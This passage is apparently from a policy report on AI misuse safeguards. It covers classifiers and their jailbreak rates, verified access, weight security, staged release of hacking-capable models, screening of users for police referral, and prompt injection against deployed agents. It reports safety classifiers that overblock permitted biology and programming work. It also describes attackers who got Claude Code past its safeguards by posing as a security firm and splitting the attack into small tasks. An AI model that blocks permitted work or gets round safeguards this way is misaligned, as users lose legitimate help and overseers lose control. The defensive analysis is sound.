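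The clearest result is the saving in compute. The newest system uses 3.5% as much compute as the older classifiers. If those classifiers added about 24% to the compute needed to run a model, as the first version did, the newest system adds less than 1%.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which overstates the improvement. In their own comparison, the version of the older system refused only 0.073% of queries, and two of the newer designs refused less than the final one. The 0.05% includes requests that the system was right to refuse, but it would still amount to 50,000 refusals in every 100 million queries.

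The evidence that the newest system is harder to beat is weaker still. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would find about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, but they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. All the researchers worked for Anthropic. They disclose that experts outside the bounty programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found approaches that worked generally against the third system in the table.

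Still, a successful jailbreak may make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions correctly. Under two techniques of the kind that had worked against the older classifiers, it answered 32% and 49% correctly. The large gap between the two worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find techniques that reduce accuracy less.

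Classifiers become much more intrusive when they cover more subjects. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has classifiers that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy its abilities by training another model on its answers. When they detect one, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Participants in an outside bounty programme found no general jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test.

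A developer can make a classifier harder to get past by having it also block requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the boundary then reaches only harmless material, but honest programmers and students lose access to that material. At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions. In August it retrained the classifier and cut the classifier's interventions by about 85%, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026). That helped people who wanted to understand their blood tests, but the model remained unusable for professional biology and drug development.

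Counting jailbreaks is therefore a poor way to judge a classifier. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are drafting a scale that rates jailbreaks by how much they add to existing tools (their marginal risk), how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work they take to use and how easily people can find them. But better classifiers will not solve every case, because honest and malicious requests can be identical.

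### Identity checks and trusted access

If a request's wording does not show whether it is honest, the developer can look at who sent it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's public models block most hacking-related work, while approved security professionals face fewer restrictions. Since October the programme has had three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes.

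| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

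An individual applicant has to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the highest tier. Anthropic bans extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities in every tier.

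OpenAI similarly blocks exploit writing for ordinary users but plans to give trusted members of its Daybreak programme more access, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

These checks take up applicants' time and reduce their privacy, and some capable people do not qualify. A researcher who works alone can get Defense Access but not permission to develop exploits, however skilled or honest they are. Most members must also let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for abuse.

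Checking someone's identity also doesn't reveal their intentions. An employee of an approved firm may be dishonest, and an outsider may steal an honest employee's account. Some of the programme's rules limit the damage. For example, members must replace their software's digital keys at least every seven days. Neither company has published figures on how many criminals its checks have kept out, so the argument for the checks is mostly theoretical. They probably deter opportunists, who would have to give their real names, better than they deter spies with false companies.

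Developers may know little about their ordinary users. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended everyone's access to both. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need a way to check nationality.

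### Protecting the weights against theft

A model's weights, or parameters, are numbers in a file. Someone who steals the file can run the model on their own computers, where the developer's classifiers and account checks do not apply, and can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer therefore has to protect the weights at least as well as it protects access to the model.

Encryption makes a stolen file useless without the key. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced encryption for saved copies of GPT-6 Astra, along with stricter isolation. But the developer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder who controls the computers where this happens may still reach them. The developer also needs to limit which employees and programs can access the decrypted weights.

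A developer can also limit how much data leaves the computers that hold the model's weights. Suppose the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and the model sends customers a million answers a day. At 2 kilobytes each, those answers take up only 2 gigabytes, so the developer could allow 5 gigabytes a day without affecting customers. Copying the weights would then take at least 200 days, which gives staff time to notice. Such limits slow down research, because engineers often need to move large files.

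There is little public evidence of how well these measures work, because companies don't publish the details of their defences and undetected thefts go unrecorded. Insiders and state intelligence agencies are probably the hardest attackers to stop. A rival can also obtain some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training its own model on the first model's answers. Fable 5 has a classifier to guard against this.

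### Staged release: Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In a staged release, the developer gives a model to selected users first and widens access as evidence of safety accumulates. When a model can be used for hacking, staged release is also meant to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers can use the same model to exploit them. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Under a scheme it called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

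Anthropic's update of 22 May, also entitled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws of all kinds in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use. The model rated 6,202 flaws in them as serious. Human experts checked 1,752 of these and found that 91% were real and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

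Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75, or 14%. The figure is low partly because the usual 90 days for a repair had not passed and Anthropic may have missed some repairs. But some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. The slow repairs reduced the value of the head start.

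Most defenders did not get access to the tools. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including more from power, water and healthcare. About 200 organisations then had access, but Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. Giving priority to software on which many others rely was defensible, but it gave only indirect help to a small hospital with its own old software.

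Foreign organisations' access also depended on the US government. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received access. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that later that month the US order cut ENISA off, while the American companies Cisco and Dragos kept access to the preview version.

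Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, cites a Bloomberg report that members of a private online chat group used the model without authorisation from the day it was announced, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They reportedly did not use it for attacks, and they apparently had only access, which Anthropic could withdraw, rather than a copy of the weights. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Giving more defenders access gets more flaws repaired, but it also means the developer has to trust more people.

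Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after it announced Mythos Preview. It gave the same underlying model, with the hacking safeguards lifted, to Glasswing members under the name Mythos 5. On 2 June, Anthropic had written that it had not yet built strong enough safeguards and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later it called its safeguards "robust enough for a general release". It had doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before launch, so they may have improved quickly, but outsiders had little time to check whether they were ready.

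Three days after the release, the US government issued its order because Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify some software flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to a recall, since no company could meet that standard. In Anthropic's later tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, so this jailbreak seems to have added little risk. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless programming more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

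Anthropic deserves credit for the delay, which gave defenders a real advantage for some weeks, but the size of that advantage is a guess. It is still unknown whether the delay prevented any serious attacks, partly because companies have not disclosed how many of the flaws attackers already knew about. Independent testing has also become less certain. AISI reportedly did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, the first time Anthropic had left it out (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

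### Why layers help less than simple arithmetic suggests

Developers usually combine these measures. OpenAI, for example, uses trained refusals, classifiers and later checks of past conversations against hacking. If three layers each stop 90% of malicious attempts, it is tempting to multiply the failure rates:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

This is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that getting past one layer says nothing about the chance of getting past the next. In general, the chance of getting past layers A, B and C is

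P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

where P(B | A) is the chance of getting past B for an attempt that has already got past A. An attempt that has beaten one safeguard probably comes from someone skilled, so the later probabilities tend to be higher than 10%.

Suppose novices make 90% of the attempts and get past any one layer 5% of the time, while experts make the other 10% and get past any one layer 55% of the time. Each layer then stops 90% of all attempts, as before.

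| Who is trying | Share of attempts | Gets past one layer | Gets past all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 90% | 5% | 0.01% |
| Experts | 10% | 55% | 16.6% |
| Everyone | 100% | 10% | 1.7% |

The three layers let through 1.7% of attempts, about 17 times the rate given by simple multiplication, and nearly all of the successful attempts come from experts. In the worst case, a single trick defeats all three layers, so the second and third add no protection. Repeated attempts raise the chance of success further, as in the case of the fraudster and the refund agent.

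In the classifier trials, Cunningham and colleagues found that two separate classifiers tended to misjudge the same conversations, so using both helped only modestly. More of the probe's mistakes were on other conversations, and combining it with one small classifier worked better than combining the two classifiers and used less compute. A developer should therefore choose layers that rely on different information. For example, a check of someone's employer is unlikely to fail for the same reason as a check of their wording.

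Adding layers usually increases wrongful refusals. If three layers each block 1% of honest requests, with little overlap, together they block almost 3%. A developer can avoid some of these refusals by having a first layer that uses little compute pass suspicious requests to a better one instead of refusing them, as Anthropic's newer systems do.

Layers are most useful when an early failure gives someone time to act. Anthropic said it aimed to make general jailbreaks of Fable 5 so slow and expensive to develop that its staff would notice the attempts and close the accounts. This approach depends on monitoring, and the company had to start keeping business customers' data for 30 days to make that possible.

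### When anyone can download the model

Most of these measures stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then do what someone who stole the weights could do. Davies reported that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than models that companies run themselves.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data works best once a model can be downloaded, because downloading the model does not restore knowledge it never had. O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. The combination helped when a user supplied the missing information, which is where filtering is weakest. But none of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the information.

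Filtering is therefore a reasonable precaution for an open-weight model that might help with biological weapons, but not a sufficient one. No comparable measure exists for hacking, because the programming skill that makes a model useful also makes it dangerous. A developer can still run the model as a service for some months before publishing the weights, to learn from real misuse and give defenders time to prepare. Publishing the weights is irreversible, though, so for a model that is very good at hacking, the most important safeguard is the decision whether to publish them.

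| Measure | Misuse addressed | Evidence | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing training data | Crimes that need specialist knowledge, such as making biological weapons | Small models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining | Under 1% more computing, and less useful models for some scientists | Users can supply the missing information |
| Training to refuse | Requests that are recognisably harmful | Expert effort to jailbreak whole systems differed 40-fold between two models, but AISI found weaknesses in all of them | Some refusals of honest requests | The knowledge remains, and retraining can remove the refusals |
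| Classifiers | Chosen subjects, such as weapons and hacking | One serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts | From 0.05% of queries refused to nearly 5% of sessions interrupted, depending on the subjects covered | Honest and malicious requests can be identical |
| Identity checks and trusted access | Dual-use work, such as testing a company's defences | Few published results | Delay, loss of privacy and exclusion of some honest experts | Dishonest insiders and stolen accounts |
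| Staged release | Attacks using abilities that defenders can use first | More than 10,000 serious flaws found, but only 75 of 530 reported to open-source maintainers fixed by late May | Most defenders and ordinary customers have to wait | Access leaks, and repairs may be too slow |
| Protecting the weights | Theft of the model, which removes most other safeguards | Almost none in public | Slower research and expensive security | Insiders and well-resourced state attackers |

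## What can a company foresee from its users' conversations?

When a filter blocks a harmful request, the person who sent it can reword it, open another account or try another company, so companies that run their own AI services also look for the people behind such requests. They can do this because every conversation passes through their computers, and some users tell a chatbot things they tell nobody else. However, novelists and frightened or angry people also write about violence, and almost none of them will ever hurt anyone.

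### From automated flag to police referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for dangerous users of ChatGPT. Automated systems scan conversations using classifiers, reasoning models and lists of blocked material. They also use hash-matching, which computes a short code from a file and compares it with the codes of known illegal images. Trained staff read what the systems flag, along with the surrounding conversation and the account's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case to investigators, who rate the risk against set criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI tells the police.

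A company can also take milder steps, such as warning the user or having the chatbot suggest a helpline. OpenAI considers how serious a violation is and whether the user has broken the rules before, and users can appeal. A warning, though, may only teach a real attacker to be more careful. A ban stops the chatbot from helping through that account, but the company can then no longer see what the person does next unless it recognises them when they come back.

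Companies can warn each other too. OpenAI's listed partners include the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, and the Tech Coalition, which works against online child abuse. Sharing codes that identify illegal images is fairly uncontroversial because the images are illegal wherever they turn up. Sharing the name of someone who wrote about violence is riskier because several companies might ban that person because of one reviewer's mistake.

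OpenAI's figures show how differently it handles the two kinds of case. According to its *Trust & transparency*, the company made 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material in the first half of 2026. US law requires companies to report such material when they find it. OpenAI made just over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, though Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for that figure. Unlike an illegal image, which is itself evidence of a crime, a violent conversation is usually only a clue to a crime that may never happen.

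### Why most alarms are false

Dangerous people are hard to pick out among a service's users, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a service has 1 billion users and 1,000 of them are planning violence. An automated detector flags 90% of the planners and only 0.1% of everyone else. Reviewers then keep 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones, which leaves 810 planners and about 10,000 people who are not planning violence.

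| Stage | People planning violence | Everyone else | Share who are planning violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | about 1 billion | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the detector | 900 | about 1 million | 0.09% |
| Kept by the reviewers | 810 | about 10,000 | 7.5% |

The detector is right about 99.9% of harmless users, yet fewer than one in a thousand of its flags is real. The reviewers remove 99% of the false alarms, and about 12 innocent people still remain for every planner. The cause is the base rate, the share of all users who are planning violence, which here is one in a million. If b is the base rate, s the share of planners who get through both stages and f the share of other people who do, the proportion of real cases at the end is

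bs ÷ (bs + (1 − b)f).

Here s is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and f is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, so 7.5% of the final cases are real. To raise that share to half, the company would have to cut f to about a twelfth of its current value.

At ten minutes each, a million reviews take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 100 full-time employees. A large company can afford that, but hiring more reviewers does not by itself make each one more accurate.

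If specialists investigated the remaining 10,810 people in a third stage and kept 80% of the real cases and 5% of the false ones, they would refer about 650 planners and 500 innocent people to the police. More than half of those referred would be planners, but the company would have missed about 350 of the original 1,000.

The result also depends heavily on how many users are planners, which nobody knows. If there were 10,000 planners among the billion users, 45% of the cases left after the first two stages would be real, but if there were only 100, fewer than 1% would be. The reviewers may do worse than the example assumes, because they read the same words that misled the detector.

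Outsiders can't check OpenAI's 200 referrals a quarter against this arithmetic. They would need to know how many accounts staff reviewed and how many of the referrals the police took seriously, but the company gave no breakdown of the figure, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

### Requests that look harmless one by one

A company can spot intruders more reliably by looking at everything an account does than by judging each request alone. Suppose one in every 10,001 accounts asking about network security belongs to an intruder, so the odds are 1 to 10,000. Suppose also that an account makes ten requests, each of which an intruder is twice as likely to make as an honest professional. One such request raises the odds only to 1 to 5,000. If the ten are independent, together they multiply the odds by 2^10 = 1,024, and the chance that the account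 belongs to an intruder rises to about 9%.

In practice, the requests are rarely independent. A professional testing a client's defences goes through much the same ten steps as an attacker, so the tenth request adds little evidence of intent beyond the first nine. The company needs other evidence, such as how many organisations the user is probing and whether they agreed to it.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign that it had detected that September and attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and got into a few. The attackers told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company, and they broke the attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a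 few important decisions.

At the campaign's peak, the attackers sent thousands of requests, often several a second. No human tester works that fast, and a company can notice the speed without judging the wording of any request. Anthropic spent about ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts and informing victims and the authorities. It could therefore foresee further attacks by this group once it had seen the pattern, though probably not from the first few requests. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic published too little technical detail for them to check its account.

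Companies also learn from requests that look harmless. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts linked to romance scammers, influence operations and Chinese law enforcement. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) adds that some of the criminals posed as a dating agency, law firms and US officials, and used ChatGPT alongside social media accounts and other tools. One user, associated with Chinese law enforcement, asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). But the same user also had it edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, which gave OpenAI evidence of a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent.

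Threat reports like these help readers learn attackers' methods, but they are a poor guide to how often companies catch attackers. Each company chooses which cases to publish, and it can't include the ones it missed. Organised groups may also be easier to recognise than a lone attacker, because they repeat themselves across many accounts and victims.

### Tumbler Ridge: a banned account and no call to police

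On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. She shot her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI's vice president of global policy confirmed the main facts about the company's part (O'Leary, 2026). In June 2025 an automated system detected Van Rootselaar's account. Staff reviewed and banned it, but did not tell the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". Van Rootselaar later used a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return, but found this account only after her name became public. About a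 dozen employees reviewed the posts, according to Van Dort (2026) in *Closing the Reporting Gap*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

The content of the conversations is less certain, because the public knows them mostly from extracts chosen by people suing the company. McIntyre (2026), in *Unsealed court documents reveal the Tumbler Ridge shooter’s conversations with ChatGPT*, counts 41 lawsuits. One is by Mark Stacey, whose wife was the educational assistant. According to his complaint, Van Rootselaar began asking for stories about torture and killing in December 2024. By May 2025 she was discussing an attack on West Edmonton Mall, a shopping centre. ChatGPT refused and said it was ending the conversation, but when she persisted it gave 67 more replies in the same thread. Days later she described a plan to attack a building in Calgary.

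The government of British Columbia has also sued OpenAI. *B.C. sues OpenAI over deadly Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the government's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police, could have prevented the attack. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits. The table compares the main allegations with OpenAI's answers. It draws on McIntyre, EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

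| Subject | What the lawsuits allege | What OpenAI answers |
|---|---|---|
| The decision in June 2025 | Investigators recommended telling the police, and the company refused twice, partly to protect its reputation and valuation | The case did not meet the threshold, Altman was not involved, and reputation and valuation played no part |
| ChatGPT's replies | It discussed attacks on real places, helped repair a gun and advised presenting violence as fiction | The quotations are selective, and ChatGPT refused over 1,800 requests and recommended professional help over 500 times |
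| Updates in autumn 2025 | They made violent content easier to get | Van Rootselaar disliked the new version, and her use fell by more than 90% |
| Warning of this attack | ChatGPT's last message, on the day of the shooting, was in a conversation titled "School Shooting Timing" | More than 10,000 messages mentioned neither the school nor any of the people suing |
| Duty to warn | OpenAI should have told the police | It does not have a therapist's duty to warn |

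The plaintiffs and OpenAI also disagree about who made the decision. Some of the lawsuits name Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) quotes another executive, Jason Kwon, as calling this "absolutely false".

If the extracts are accurate, OpenAI could have seen by June 2025 that Van Rootselaar had discussed attacking particular places. It could have foreseen that she might be violent, but could hardly have foreseen that she would attack this school eight months later. The difference matters because the therapist in *Tarasoff* had a duty to protect a victim they could identify. Sharma (2026) notes in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has applied such a duty to an AI company.

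OpenAI's strongest point is that the attack was not imminent in June. But a rule that requires imminence will miss most people who plan months ahead, particularly if the company bans them and can no longer monitor them. The 1,800 refusals show that ChatGPT's training often worked, which supports OpenAI's case, but so many refusals to one person are also a warning sign, and a company can count them automatically.

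The second account may be a bigger problem for OpenAI than the decision in June. To find it, the company only had to recognise someone it had already judged dangerous enough to ban, whereas reviewers deciding whether to refer the first account had to predict what a stranger would do. Recognising a banned user is still difficult if the person has a new email address and device, and the public evidence does not show how well Van Rootselaar hid.

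No one knows whether a call to the police would have prevented the shooting. The police would have had to find Van Rootselaar, take the conversations seriously and have legal grounds for action that would still have had an effect eight months later. OpenAI argues that the cases belong in British Columbia because they involve local policing, mental health treatment and gun regulation. The federal court in California will hear OpenAI's motion to dismiss on 11 February 2027.

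### Florida State University: what OpenAI says it could not know

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and injured several others. A widow says ChatGPT helped him plan the attack. Sutton (2026) reports in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* that a survivor, Reese Gourley, filed her own suit in August 2026 against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies.

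OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss one of the suits. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the shooting. It also invokes the right to free speech. In Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, the widow replies that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct.

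The argument about knowledge is harder to make in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where staff had read some of the conversations and discussed what to do. In Florida, if nobody at OpenAI had looked at the account before the attack, the victims have to show that somebody should have. Whether they can show this depends on what the gunman wrote. Any student might ask how busy a campus building gets, but the question would be much more worrying after several about guns and earlier shootings.

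A company would be wrong to conclude from the two cases that it is safer to look at less of its users' conversations. A failure to notice may be easier to defend than a decision not to act, but ignorance did not protect Docusearch, which sold a stalker his victim's place of work.

The two kinds of claim also call for different preventive measures. A claim that OpenAI should have called the police concerns what the company knew about a person, while a claim that ChatGPT helped plan the shooting concerns the product and could succeed even if no employee knew the gunman existed. OpenAI could prevent claims about the product by improving ChatGPT's answers, without reporting anyone.

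### Looser criteria and calls for new laws

OpenAI had begun to change its referral rules before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to O'Leary. Under the looser criteria, staff can refer someone who has not discussed a target, a method and a time if they see a potential risk of imminent violence. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account banned in June 2025 if the company discovered it today. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use.

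A company can easily write a rule that catches an attacker it already knows about. OpenAI hasn't said how many other accounts from June 2025 it would also have reported to the police under its new criteria, and outsiders can't judge the criteria without that number.

Bot Mutiny summarises further changes that OpenAI announced in October 2026. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. It will be more cautious with people whose recent conversations contain warning signs, and may end conversations in which someone fixates on violence. OpenAI also wants to apply the stricter limits to anyone it believes is under 18, even without such signs. These measures depend less on predicting who is dangerous, and a user who is misjudged loses an answer rather than being visited by the police. OpenAI plans to publish regular safety reports from early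 2027.

In February 2026, Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, said the government would regulate AI companies if OpenAI did not change, and the premier of British Columbia, David Eby, called for national rules on when AI companies should contact the police. Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, urged ministers to bring chatbots under a planned law on harmful online content. Van Dort proposes a legal framework for reporting serious online threats, so that reporting no longer depends on each company's policy.

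A legal duty to report would help careful companies as well as victims. Those companies would know what the law requires, and a rival could not attract users by promising never to report them. But if companies faced penalties only for failing to report, they would probably refer every doubtful case, leaving the police to sort them.

### Where to set the threshold

Suppose the company in the earlier example lowers its threshold. The detector now flags 95% of the planners and 0.5% of everyone else. Reviewers then keep 95% of the correct flags and 2% of the false ones.

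| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Planners reported | 810 | about 900 |
| Planners missed | 190 | about 100 |
| Other people reported | about 10,000 | about 100,000 |
| Share of reports that are real | 7.5% | 0.9% |

The company finds about 90 more planners but reports about 90,000 more innocent people, or nearly 1,000 for each extra planner. If the police can stop one attack for every ten planners they hear about, preventing each additional attack requires nearly 10,000 mistaken reports. Some people would accept that to prevent a school shooting. But the police would also have ten times as many reports to check, and might overlook a real planner they would otherwise have found.

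The harm from a mistaken report depends largely on how the police respond. A phone call or a visit from someone trained in mental health does much less damage than armed officers at the door. The harm also depends on the country, because a company that must report users to the police everywhere will sometimes have to report them to a government that persecutes its critics. OpenAI's own threat report described police who used ChatGPT in such persecution.

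In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) opposes a lower threshold. He accepts that, in hindsight, a report would have been better than a ban alone in this case. But he warns that a duty to report would encourage companies to watch their users more closely, and would be hard to confine to chatbots because emails, text messages and online documents also pass through technology companies. He wants companies to disclose their criteria and publish yearly totals of their reports to the authorities, and he wants government to set uniform standards if the criteria prove too strict.

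Geist's proposal would help outsiders judge the rules, but it would not by itself identify the next attacker. He also thinks the public should judge OpenAI by whether it followed its own process. That is too generous if the process was bad, and it arguably was, because it required a threat to be imminent even when the user had already discussed particular targets.

Another worry is that people will stop asking for help if they fear a police visit. ChatGPT recommended professional help to Van Rootselaar more than 500 times without preventing the attack, but the same suggestion may work with someone less determined. Fear of the police may also lead people to present real plans as fiction, which would make it harder for the company to tell them from people writing novels.

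The best evidence on the effects of a duty to warn comes from therapy. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared US states, which had adopted laws on therapists' duty to warn at different times. He estimated that a mandatory duty raised homicides by about 5%, possibly because patients avoided treatment or therapists avoided discussing violence. This is one statistical study, and other differences between the states could explain some of the effect. The effect may also differ for chatbots, since few people read about a chatbot's legal duties before choosing it. Still, the study shows that a duty to warn could lead to some deaths even if it prevents others.

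It therefore seems better for a company to lower its threshold for careful human review than its threshold for calling the police. More review also intrudes on users, because a stranger reads their private conversations, but it does not put an innocent person under police suspicion. The company could then refer the few cases in which someone returns after a ban, names a target or tries to get a weapon, even if they have not mentioned a date for an attack. If OpenAI's new reports included how many referrals the police found to be real threats, outsiders could begin to judge whether its threshold for referral is right.

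## What can an organisation using another company's model foresee?

An online shop that runs an agent on another company's model sees only its own customers, whereas OpenAI can look for dangerous behaviour among all of ChatGPT's users. The shop also knows much less about the model than the developer does. But it decides what the agent can read and do, which largely determines how much damage an attacker can cause through the agent.

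### What the deployer knows

The shop's staff know how many refunds they pay on a normal day and which products thieves like to resell. They also know which records the agent can search and whether it can send emails or pay out money. The model's developer usually knows none of this. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that developers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once someone connects a model to particular tools in a particular business.

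The shop usually can't inspect the model's training or learn about weaknesses the developer has not found or published. It also can't see attacks on the developer's other customers, so if a gang tries the same trick on ten shops, an eleventh won't know about it unless somebody warns it.

The model may also change after the shop has tested it. Claude Fable 5, for example, came back from its suspension in June 2026 with a classifier that interrupted harmless programming more often. Another update might make an agent easier for customers to manipulate. A deployer can partly protect itself by rerunning a set of test conversations, including hostile ones, after every update.

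### Why prompt injection has no complete fix

Hidden instructions are the attack that most clearly separates AI agents from older software. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's NCSC, David C compares them with SQL injection, an older attack on websites. In that older attack, someone types database commands into a box meant for something else, such as a name, and a badly written website runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the commands and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command.

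A language model has no such separation. The owner's instructions, the customer's message and any web page the agent reads reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next. Developers can train the model to prioritise the owner's instructions, and they can mark outside text as untrusted or scan for suspicious phrases. These measures make attacks harder, but an attacker can always reword an instruction. David C therefore thinks there may never be a complete fix, and warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

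Some suppliers agree. *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's chief, Mick McNeil, as saying, "No vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection." McNeil also holds that the banks stay accountable, which suits a supplier because it leaves the losses with the customer. But the technical point matches the NCSC's.

David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a trusted program that an outsider can trick into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. So the worst result of a prompt injection is whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. A deployer can work this out from the tools it gives the agent, without knowing anything about the model's training. If it could not tolerate that result, it should give the agent fewer tools or not use a language model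 for the job.

Six national cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US give similar advice in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), published on 1 May (CISA, 2026). They recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access. They say an agent should have only the permissions its task requires, and a person should approve actions that are costly or hard to reverse. They also recommend giving agents little autonomy at first and more as evidence accumulates, and suggest using Young and Leveson's method to find dangerous combinations of parts.

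The document contains more than a hundred recommendations, far too many for a small shop to follow. Limiting permissions is probably the best place to start, because it reduces the damage from attacks that the other measures fail to detect. It also reduces the damage an agent can do when there is no attacker. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks after an agent acted in a way its user did not intend.

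### Cline, Meta and a vending machine

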